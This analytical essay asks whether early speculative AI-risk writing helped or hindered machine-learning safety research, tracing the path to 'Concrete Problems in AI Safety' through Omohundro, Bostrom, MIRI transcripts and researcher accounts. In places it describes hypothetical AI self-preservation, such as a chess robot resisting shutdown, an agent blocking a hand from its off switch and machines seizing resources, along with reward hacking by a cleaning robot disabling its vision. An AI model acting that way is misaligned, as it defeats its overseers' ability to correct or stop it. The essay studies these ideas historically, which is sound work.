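# Did early speculative writing on AI risk help or hinder machine learning safety research?

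## The early writing, the 2016 research agenda and the question between them

Research on AI safety studies how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Much of this work now takes place within machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or from trial and error. Researchers there test their ideas on existing systems. The subject began with a small group of writers, most of them outside machine learning, who argued between about 2000 and 2014 that machines far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) then presented five safety problems as ordinary machine learning questions that researchers could immediately study by experiment.

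Observers disagree about how speculative AI risk writing affected later ML-framed agendas. The speculative writing consists of essays, papers and books from about 2000 to 2014 that reasoned about future superhuman AI without experiments on existing systems. ML-framed agendas are lists of safety problems, described in the language of machine learning, that researchers can study on current systems. "Speculative" here describes the method, not the quality. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, even dates a turn towards more rigorous reasoning to the 2000s, when writers on the subject took up decision theory and began to treat an AI system as an agent that maximises expected value.

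### The writers and their arguments

Much of this literature starts from an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965 and called an intelligence explosion. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, the smarter machines find further improvements, and the process repeats until they soon far exceed human intelligence. If this happened quickly, people would have little chance to correct a badly designed machine by trial and error.

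Eliezer Yudkowsky built his early work around this prospect. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute first aimed to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI and only later turned to the dangers of such a machine. It then took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described goal systems meant to make a mind benevolent, though Burden reports that Yudkowsky now regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete. His essays of the following years reached a general readership on the web. Many appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and the discussion site LessWrong grew out of them. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about the intelligence explosion, and MIRI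 later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in a more academic setting, the 2008 Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, for readers interested in disasters of every kind. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the topic to cite. Most of his argument concerns human error. He held that people imagine an AI by putting themselves in its place, yet two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He thought they also picture intelligence as the gap between a dull person and Einstein, which is a dot on the scale from amoeba to human, and so underrate what a machine beyond that dot could do. The path to catastrophe he feared most was that researchers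 would pile up algorithms that work, without a deep understanding of the whole, and mistakenly assume that the result would be friendly.

The chapter was unflattering to the people who would have to act on it. Yudkowsky compared the early hope that a neural network would turn out to be intelligent with alchemy. Hibbard (2006), a technically minded reader, objected before publication in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had cited his work as a technical failure while confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm.

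Steve Omohundro, of Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, spoke to AI researchers directly. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that giving a machine harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless. He presented the paper that March at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help its game, and to keep its current goal, because a different goal would mean less chess. These are instrumental goals, worth having because they help with almost any purpose. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies drives.

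He supported this with a theorem from economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of the talk, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up fuel and never ending up better off. The expected utility theorem shows more generally that an agent can suffer such losses if it does not act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). A machine that can rewrite itself therefore has reason to remove such flaws, and then to protect its utility function from change. He admitted a few exceptions, such as a utility function that rewards its own alteration, but otherwise claimed that the result held for neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. This generality is part of why the argument is speculative in the sense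 above. It rests on what any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system would have reason to do, and he did not test it on any system.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book argues that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not have humane aims. It also argues, developing a point from Omohundro, that machines with very different goals will still tend to seek the same instrumental ones. Bostrom added that machines might progress quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. His best-known illustration is a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into a factory for them. Giving the machine a more modest goal may not avoid the problem. As Burden explains, a machine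 told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting, with ever more resources.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator, explains that the danger in Bostrom's argument comes from a machine that pursues exactly the goal it has, when that goal is flawed. This corrects critics, who often thought the worry was that a clever machine would stupidly misread its instructions. GiveWell's staff called the argument highly speculative but still thought it plausible enough to prepare for. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book, and it introduced the subject to many people who had never read Yudkowsky or Omohundro.

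### The open letter of 2015

GiveWell judged that mainstream computer scientists had paid these risks limited attention before 2015. In January of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce existential risks (risks to the survival of humanity), published a mild open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Announcing it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) wrote that AI was advancing fast enough that researchers should now work on making it robust and beneficial as well as capable.

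The open letter's early signatories matter more to this question than its wording. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific association; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; and all three founders of Google DeepMind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed the letter, which the association's magazine later printed as a *Letter to the Editor*.

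The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which gave many examples of worthwhile research but was explicitly not exhaustive. Loss of control over advanced machines was one of many concerns it covered. That breadth makes the signatures hard to interpret. GiveWell's staff could not tell how far the signatories meant to support work on loss of control in particular, and someone who cared only about reliable software could have signed in good faith.

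Within days, on 15 January, Musk gave $10 million for grants, run by the Future of Life Institute, to fund the research the letter called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The institute's call for proposals had four headings in computer science: verification (whether engineers built a system as specified), validity (whether they specified the right system), security (deliberate manipulation by outsiders) and control (human authority over a system once it runs). Law, ethics, economics and education had separate headings. One of the grants supported Paul Christiano, who acknowledged it the next year in "Concrete Problems", which he co-wrote.

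### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The paper appeared in June 2016 with six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, then a new laboratory, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. They were machine learning researchers at the places where the field was moving fastest, but some already had ties to people who worried about advanced AI. By August 2015, Amodei and Steinhardt were scientific advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, for which GiveWell had prepared its overview.

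Their subject was accidents. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, yet the system built for it and put into use did harm that nobody expected. The definition says nothing about how intelligent the system is, and it leaves out deliberate misuse. They sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective; or may know the right one but find it too expensive to check often; or may specify it correctly and still get bad behaviour because the system learns from too little data or from the wrong data. Five problems come out of this, and the authors illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

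- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess should not switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, even if it can seldom ask anyone.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, the robot should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
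- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office should not cause harm on a factory floor, where conditions differ from those of its training.

Some of these problems already had a long history in machine learning, while others had been discussed more in the speculative writing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave three reasons to take them up in 2016: the promise of reinforcement learning, the move to more complex agents and environments, and the growing autonomy of deployed systems. It also proposed experiments for each problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described the list as "a commonly cited taxonomy" and tested three of its problems against real cases.

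Amodei and colleagues were polite about the earlier literature but kept their distance from it. They cited *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion, and wrote that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking such scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Under the heading "Futurist Community", they credited the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI with studying safety in future systems, and noted that MIRI had examined a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". In their account, neither group had done much on modern machine learning. It is unclear from the paper whether they kept their distance because they found the older framing unhelpful, as they wrote, because its reputation would have put readers off, or both.

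### Three claims

The groundwork claim is that the speculative writing led research agendas framed in terms of machine learning to appear sooner, or to appear at all, by supplying problems, recruits and eventually money. The poisoned-well claim is that the writing damaged the subject's reputation and so made these agendas harder to launch. The independence claim is that the agendas would have appeared at about the same time without the writing, because machine learning systems were becoming powerful enough to behave in unintended ways that their makers had to study.

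Evidence for the groundwork claim need not count against the poisoned-well claim, though people often argue as if it did. The same text can draw one reader in and put another off, and Omohundro met both reactions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled listeners who stood up at his lectures, red in the face, and shouted objections. In the same post he welcomed a recent paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that turned his argument into a formal model. Neither reaction is much evidence by itself, because the effect on the field depends on whether the angry listeners would otherwise have worked on AI safety and whether the enthusiasts would otherwise have done something else.

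What matters is therefore the size of each effect, and the net effect once both are in. A simple sum makes this plain:

actual date = date without the writing − years saved + years lost

Only the actual date is on record. The other figures below are invented, and every row fits a paper that came out in 2016.

| Date without the writing | Years saved | Years lost | Actual date | Net effect of the writing |
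|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 2 | 2016 | three years sooner |
| 2014 | 1 | 3 | 2016 | two years later |
| 2016 | 4 | 4 | 2016 | none |
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 2016 | none |

If the early writing saved some years of research and lost others, the groundwork and poisoned-well claims are both partly true. They conflict only when someone presents one of them as the whole story. The independence claim can be true either because the writing had little effect or because it had large helpful and harmful effects that cancelled out. In the second case, there would be both researchers whom the writing deterred and researchers whom it converted.

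The sum simplifies the history because it counts years and people but leaves out the quality of an agenda and how much influence each person had. Gaining one author for a six-author paper may matter more than a hundred readers who were unmoved. "Without the writing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody wrote about superhuman AI between 2000 and 2014, that somebody made the same arguments in a more sober tone, or that machine learning researchers made them first. Each is a different alternative history to compare with the actual one, so a person can consistently believe that Yudkowsky's essays did more good than silence would have done but less than a better advocate would have.

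## The case that the writing laid the groundwork

People who think the early writing laid the groundwork usually start with what researchers say about their own careers. Modern AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, "grew from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and many of today's most prominent researchers say his writing, including his very long Harry Potter fan fiction, was formative in their decision to join the field. This testimony is about the field today. There is better evidence about the 2016 agenda, because at least two of the people who wrote "Concrete Problems" had argued with Yudkowsky in person years earlier, and MIRI kept a transcript.

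### The six authors before 2016

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky to discuss what they thought was wrong with MIRI's strategy. Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of GiveWell, had called the meeting, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, also attended. MIRI's published summary (MIRI 2014) describes the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Karnofsky began by admitting that he often complained about MIRI's strategy with Amodei and Steinhardt but didn't really know what MIRI was doing.

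In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) released with the summary, both visitors argue in detail with the speculative case and reject much of it. Yudkowsky asked them to picture an AI that can make people happy only by making them smile. Its makers watch it work ten thousand times and are satisfied. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, covers everything with smiling faces, and makes nobody happy. He called this a context change, because the machine now operates under different conditions from those of the trials, so good results in the trials guarantee little. Steinhardt thought this would be "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei objected that a machine able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what causes smiles, so it would be odd for its designers to have given it such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the machine understood the difference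 between smiling and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the machine.

Amodei also suggested, more generally, that an AI with a mistaken picture of the world would probably fail before it could threaten anyone, so safety and competence might tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that a working AI could still be unsafe.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt came closer to agreeing on the shutdown problem, which resembles Omohundro's chess robot example. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an agent that tries to build a tall stack of red blocks but lets a person reach its off switch, even though being switched off would leave the stack shorter. Steinhardt proposed an agent that builds as high as it can but must always stop when a certain light comes on. Yudkowsky pointed out that this agent would still block the person's hand from reaching the switch. Steinhardt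 agreed and concluded that the problem was important, but that researchers needed to solve several others first.

One of their disagreements was about how MIRI could interest academics in a problem. Amodei thought it would be enough to explain in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, since academics were clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky doubted this and expected to have to solve half or more of a problem himself before anyone else would take it up. The 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems", follows Amodei's approach fairly closely. It describes its five problems mostly in prose, suggests experiments, and leaves most of the formal work to its readers.

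Steinhardt gave MIRI similar advice three months later. According to notes by MIRI (2014), he told Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014 to motivate safety by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to the growing number of autonomous systems that people rely on. He also recommended thinking about a sliding scale from today's systems to those a few decades ahead. He disagreed with the orthogonality thesis (the view of goals and intelligence that Bostrom's book later set out), which he had noticed on MIRI's website, but still thought the problem "really important". Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar case, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people disliked it, fearing it would draw researchers into work of almost no value.

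MIRI was already discussing the 2016 paper's framing in January 2014, and its advocate was Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the paper. The notes fit both a supporter's reading, that he worked out the framing by arguing with MIRI, and a sceptic's, that he brought it with him from computer science.

By 2015 Steinhardt was making his case to other AI researchers in an essay called *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. It moves from "ordinary engineering" to "extraordinary engineering" and then to near-term research that serves long-term goals, so it is plausibly a halfway point between the arguments at MIRI and the 2016 paper. Steinhardt distinguished advanced AI, meaning systems that do more complex and more general tasks than those of the day, from highly capable AI, meaning systems that outperform people in all or nearly all domains. He noted that there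 had been a great deal of recent discussion of AI risk, mentioning MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's bestseller and the $10 million for research, and he thought AI researchers should therefore set out their own opinions. Among dated texts by any of the six from before the paper, this essay comes closest to saying that the speculative writing had prompted them to write. It doesn't quite say so, because his list of people in the discussion also included Russell, Horvitz and Dietterich, who were senior figures in mainstream AI.

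Paul Christiano was closer to the early group than either of them. In the October 2013 transcript, Muehlhauser mentions that "Paul" is developing a result in probabilistic logic from a November 2012 MIRI workshop and has just lectured on it at Harvard. The transcript gives no surname, but this is almost certainly Christiano. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom suggests topics for graduate students and lists Christiano's work on approval-directed agents (machines that choose the actions their overseer would approve of) next to MIRI's technical agenda. Christiano also influenced MIRI. Its agenda for machine learning systems, Taylor et al. (2016), cited his writing of the previous year for the point that safety techniques have to keep working as systems become more intelligent. By then he was one of the people producing the literature, so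 it would be misleading to treat him as an outside reader whom it converted.

It is unclear whether Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané had read any of this before 2016. Amodei said afterwards that all the authors had found they shared a view of the paper and of what had come before it, but their agreement in 2016 does not show how each of them arrived at that view.

Amodei's account is the most explicit. Conn (2016) published an interview with him, *Transcript*, in August, two months after the paper. He said he had been aware of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a while and had read their work, which he found "quite thought provoking", but he believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of system that exist. He had also read the machine learning literature on safety, which he found scattered and often tied to particular applications. Between the two bodies of work he saw "a middle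 space" for principled but much more concrete thinking about systems in use or likely to appear within a few years.

On this account, the speculative writing helped define the paper's position as a middle ground by supplying one of the two extremes. But Amodei could have reviewed the scattered technical literature and drawn an agenda from it even if the speculative writing had not existed. In the same interview, he traced his interest in safety to the brittle systems he had worked with at Baidu and Google.

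The order of events gives some support to the claim that the writing laid the groundwork. In August 2016 Amodei said he had been in AI for a couple of years. He was still a biophysicist when he argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces, so he had met the speculative case before he had the jobs that he credited for his interest. He may still be right that the jobs moved him to act, since people can reject most of an argument and take the subject seriously only after they see something fail.

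Six people wrote "Concrete Problems". Two of them had debated MIRI's strategy with its founder over 62 pages of transcript, and a third had worked on MIRI's mathematics. Muehlhauser complained to Steinhardt in 2014 that the AI researchers he approached had usually never studied long-term safety at all, so this many connections would be surprising among six typical machine learning researchers. The simplest form of the independence claim does not predict them.

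But contact with MIRI doesn't show that a researcher's later safety work depended on it. Someone who already worries about the consequences of technology is more likely both to seek out MIRI and to write a safety paper, even if the contact has no effect on the paper. Amodei told Conn's listeners that he wanted to think about the social impact of his work. Steinhardt thought safety was important but rejected several of MIRI's reasons for thinking so. Either man might have come to work on safety without MIRI, though perhaps later.

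### The argument in Montreal

David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, remembers that the writing irritated researchers into discussing a subject they had ignored.

Krueger came to Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Only a handful of groups worked on it then, and Yoshua Bengio, one of its pioneers, was among his supervisors. Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would look forward to machines replacing humanity, or would not have thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth". The others looked at him as if he were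 crazy and seemed surprised that anyone had a view.

Then *Superintelligence* came out, and the press spread a simplified version of its argument. According to Krueger, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Bengio said people read too much science fiction. He went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns, and sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list with an article critical of the 2015 open letter.

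Krueger replied to the list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He wrote that the research priorities document behind the letter lacked urgency, and he suspected that its drafters had kept it mild on purpose to gain wider support. He wanted a radical refocusing of research, and thought political change was an even bigger priority, since the immediate rewards of powerful AI would tempt companies and nations to take long-term risks. He also pointed out that the document was darker than the article suggested, with a passage on machines that resist being switched off and on research into preventing this. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In-person arguments went on around it for weeks or months. The one Krueger remembers best is Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

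Krueger concludes that the book started valuable discussions which would otherwise not have happened for a long time. He thinks researchers had been happy to dismiss the subject, and engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

Part of this has independent support. In January 2014, before the book appeared, Muehlhauser complained of the same indifference. A researcher would tell him that AI was 300 years away, then admit to having read nothing on the question. Muehlhauser was no more neutral than Krueger, but he was talking to different people. Other people also wrote 34 of the replies in the thread, so it seems to have been more than a quarrel between a student and his supervisor.

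The claim about what would otherwise have happened is much less secure. Krueger himself notes that Russell began speaking publicly about the danger around the same time, though to less attention. If Bostrom had never published, Russell might have started the same arguments, and they would have been harder to dismiss as science fiction because he wrote a standard textbook. Krueger is also judging a debate in which he wrote nearly a third of the messages, and he has stayed on the same side since. He admits that he remembers few of the conversations from before the book, and his comparison depends on that period.

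Engaging with a subject is also different from working on it. Bengio engaged in 2014 and 2015 to dismiss the concern, and changed his mind only years later. The provocation supports the groundwork claim only if some of the people it provoked went on to do technical work. The better evidence of that is Steinhardt's essay, which responded to the public discussion, and "Concrete Problems" itself, which arguably did too. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that launched the paper on Google's research blog, Olah wrote that AI risks had received a lot of public attention but that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. Olah was presenting the paper as a correction to the earlier discussion. Without that loud and imprecise debate, there would have been less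 to correct, and perhaps less reason to write the paper in 2016.

Krueger, who as a student brought the argument into Bengio's lab, is also a mixed case, because he owed only part of it to the speculative writing. Before he reached Montreal, he knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were arguing about AI takeover, and he thought their arguments were pretty good. But they never quite convinced him that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over. He feared instead that competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines piece by piece, and he connected this fear with his disappointment at what technology had done for society so far.

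### Money and meetings

Karnofsky is the best-documented case of the writing leading to funding. He first encountered the idea in 2007 and found parts of it intriguing and other parts senseless, as he recounted in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). For years he regarded AI risk as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, in the words of his post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led. But he kept talking to MIRI. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) covers a meeting on 16 January 2014 in 41 pages and mentions three earlier conversations with him. In 2016 he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year and a larger "bet" than its other causes.

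He changed his mind because he stopped assuming that the experts had strong grounds for not worrying and simply didn't bother to explain them. He gave up that assumption as he got to know machine learning researchers, watched how people received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of the Puerto Rico conference. He also thought that Bostrom's message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, only clearer and more careful. This is good evidence that the literature as a whole influenced a large funder, but weaker evidence that Yudkowsky's part of it did, since he had known Yudkowsky's arguments for seven years without changing his mind.

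This money could have given "Concrete Problems" only limited support. Open Philanthropy made its large commitment in the year the paper appeared, too late to pay for most of the thinking behind it. The Future of Life Institute made its grants earlier, and one supported Christiano, but Google employed three of the paper's six authors. OpenAI, which employed Schulman, is harder to classify because Musk, who admired Bostrom's book, helped found it.

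Bostrom did not think that work of this sort depended on donors like Karnofsky. In his May 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he said that research with near-term relevance "will likely be funded in any case", and that philanthropists should concentrate on the more peculiar problems that would arise only with human-level or superintelligent machines. "Concrete Problems" has near-term relevance almost by design. Bostrom had every reason to think well of what his book had achieved, so his remark is evidence against that dependence. The evidence is a little weaker because Musk's $10 million had arrived four months earlier, and the funding that Bostrom took for granted may have included money that the speculative writing had helped to raise.

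Meetings may have mattered more than grants. Within months of the publication of *Superintelligence*, Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the Future of Life Institute's research priorities document, with input from Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a major laboratory. An ordinary machine learning conference might have held a session on reliability, but unlike the institute, it would have had little reason to invite Muehlhauser.

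### "Everyone else downstream"

The boldest version of the groundwork claim credits the whole field to Yudkowsky rather than tracing his influence through separate channels. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made it in 2022, during an online dispute over how far to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts. A critic had pointed out that researchers at a dozen organisations now gave less weight to the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky had predicted than when they entered the field. Gwern replied that without Yudkowsky there would have been no such researchers, because he "created the AI safety field as we know it, with everyone else downstream". Gwern included even Bostrom in that group and described *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's work with an Oxford logo added.

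Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's mailing list since about 2003, recalled that many of its readers took it for granted that any advanced AI would automatically be friendly, even though they were unusually interested in the subject. This recollection is the most persuasive part of Gwern's argument. It suggests that years of repetition were needed before many people found it obvious that an AI could be intelligent without having good values. If so, the fact that the idea seems obvious now is little reason to assume that somebody would soon have thought of it anyway. Gwern also cited Karnofsky, who credited the community around MIRI with a major part in making people take AI risk seriously.

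Another participant in the dispute cited a message that Bostrom sent on 6 December 1998 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Bostrom was therefore ahead of Yudkowsky on one of the central ideas. A third participant responded that the book's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion takes many of its terms from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. The message weakens the claim that everything goes back to Yudkowsky. It does much less to weaken the claim that speculative writing laid the groundwork, because Bostrom's work is speculative writing too, and a literature with two independent sources would have been more likely to appear even without one of them.

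Tracing who learned from whom also doesn't show what would have happened without that influence. To show that safety research depended on the early writing, one has to argue that nobody else would have filled the gap, and Gwern mostly assumed this. One of the disputants accepted that Karnofsky's story supported Gwern, but declined to say whether Yudkowsky had raised concern about AI above the level it would otherwise have reached, because he had not thought through the alternative.

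The word "downstream" covers very different kinds of influence across the dozen organisations. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, which was on the list. Mila, the Montreal institute that grew out of Bengio's lab, was also on it. In 2013 people in that lab were training neural networks and, if Krueger remembers correctly, had hardly thought about superhuman AI. At most, Yudkowsky's influence could explain why some people there later worried about it. "Concrete Problems" required both concern about accidents and knowledge of how to build and test learning systems, and the speculative writers contributed little to that knowledge.

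## The case that the writing made a technical agenda harder to launch

An experimental agenda needed machine learning researchers, and according to the poisoned-well claim, the speculative writing put some of them off. On this account, a researcher who hears of AI risk has little time to look into it and judges it by whatever is easiest to find, which may be the work of its least credible advocate. The researcher then judges everyone linked with the topic the same way, including people who disagree with that advocate. Newcomers who want to work on safety have to put effort into showing that they are different, which leaves less for research. Some decide that it isn't worth the trouble and keep quiet.

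There is good evidence that newcomers distanced themselves and some evidence for the two steps before that. The last step matters most because the field would lose people there, but people who keep quiet seldom leave a record.

### A recruitment page from 2003

In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism, was asking machine learning researchers about AI risk. He reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (Kaufman, 2017) that many of them did not know anyone was trying to reduce the risks from superintelligence. Others had heard of the effort and associated it mainly with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky, which extended to everything this researcher connected with him, including effective altruism. The researcher pointed to "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", a page about the kind of people Yudkowsky hoped to hire to build a self-improving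 AI, and called it clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman admitted that he had at first taken the page for a parody.

Yudkowsky warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses" and that competition for them would be tight. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not hold a youthful mistake against anyone forever. He also said he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He meant unsuitable applicants, but a researcher with a doctorate in AI could easily think he meant them too.

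This case shows the first two steps clearly. The researcher judged a whole subject by one bad text, and the judgement reached a charitable movement that Yudkowsky did not run. Kaufman suggested that the old page, a boastful job advertisement, counted for so much because it was much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's recent work. Few experts can quickly check an argument about superhuman machines.

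The researcher reacted almost as badly to a long theoretical paper, Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Kaufman dated it to 2007, but its copyright date is 2002, so both texts that offended the researcher are early work. People credit later texts with laying the groundwork. Researchers who thank Yudkowsky for their careers usually mean his later essays and fiction, and the reception of Bostrom's book influenced Karnofsky. If Yudkowsky had made the same arguments but never published the 2003 page, the field might have kept the benefit and avoided this particular harm.

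But a person's old writing still affects their reputation, and Yudkowsky did not disown the page. When Kaufman asked whether he now saw it as something to retract or as a scientist would see an old paper with outdated conclusions, Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper.

Kaufman's report is only one anonymous case, from a year after "Concrete Problems" came out. He did not say that this person would otherwise have worked on safety, so we can't count the case as a deterred researcher. The possible damage was also limited because many people had never heard of the effort, and a text can't put off someone who knows neither it nor its reputation. But the researchers most likely to search for material on AI risk were those already curious about it, and losing them would have hurt the field most.

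### Public dismissals in 2015 and 2016

After *Superintelligence*, well-known researchers dismissed the subject in public. Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn quoted the remark in her introduction to the 2016 interview with Amodei. She had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Yet when they described their own research, they brought up control, transparency and bias. They seem to have objected more to the long-term framing than to the problems.

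Bostrom spoke that year at a major AI conference in Phoenix, where most of the audience were computer scientists. Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he saw a number of people complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged open-mindedness without endorsing his ideas, and Conitzer assumed that most shrugged and went back to work. On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, director of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a supportive laugh by observing that the talk had been blissfully devoid of data, though he quickly added that the problem made this unavoidable. Moshe Vardi of Rice said it was as if everyone had responded to the discovery of the structure of DNA by listing ways to abuse it.

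These reactions were hostile to Bostrom's argument, but some of the same people supported research on safety. Etzioni had co-written a 1994 paper that called on the field to formalise Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people, and Amodei and colleagues cited it as an earlier call for work on safety. Dietterich had signed the open letter a year before he told the Phoenix audience that he doubted an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Conitzer held one of the Musk-funded grants. These three could therefore separate the subject from its best-known advocate, contrary to the second step of the poisoned-well account. But they were established researchers, and a graduate student might have found it riskier to make the same distinction in front of a supervisor who laughed at Etzioni's joke.

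Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, worried that readers took Bostrom's book to be about his field and quoted it "as gospel". In *Review of Superintelligence*, Lawrence (2016) explained that he had never considered himself an AI researcher, but the public now saw machine learning as AI. His longer critique that May, *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), compared the book to an Ian Fleming novel, in which technical detail makes a fragile plot more plausible. He wanted to stop implausible ideas from becoming memes in a debate he considered very important.

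Lawrence's main objections were technical. He argued that Bostrom never defined intelligence and made little use of uncertainty. Any forecast of a complex world relies on simplifications, and their errors grow the further ahead one looks, until more computing power no longer helps. Lawrence thought an intelligent agent would respond to this by holding back, whereas Bostrom's machine keeps consuming resources because it is unsure whether it has reached its goal. Lawrence also doubted that a superintelligent machine would have one simple final goal, since even the simplest human balances several conflicting ones.

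Lawrence's case mostly doesn't bear on the poisoned-well claim, which is about reputation. He read the book and found its arguments weak. A researcher who does that and then works on something different isn't acting from prejudice, unless the weak arguments also put him off better ones. Lawrence wasn't put off the wider subject. He wrote that automated decisions already raised many problems that needed addressing, and he accepted an invitation to give a seminar at Bostrom's institute.

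Academics' reluctance lasted well beyond 2016. Krueger told Transformer that most of them had seen alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her comparison fits the poisoned-well claim, but it is as much about the community as about its writing. People can become wary of zeal, or of a close group of friends who want them to join, without reading anything the group has published.

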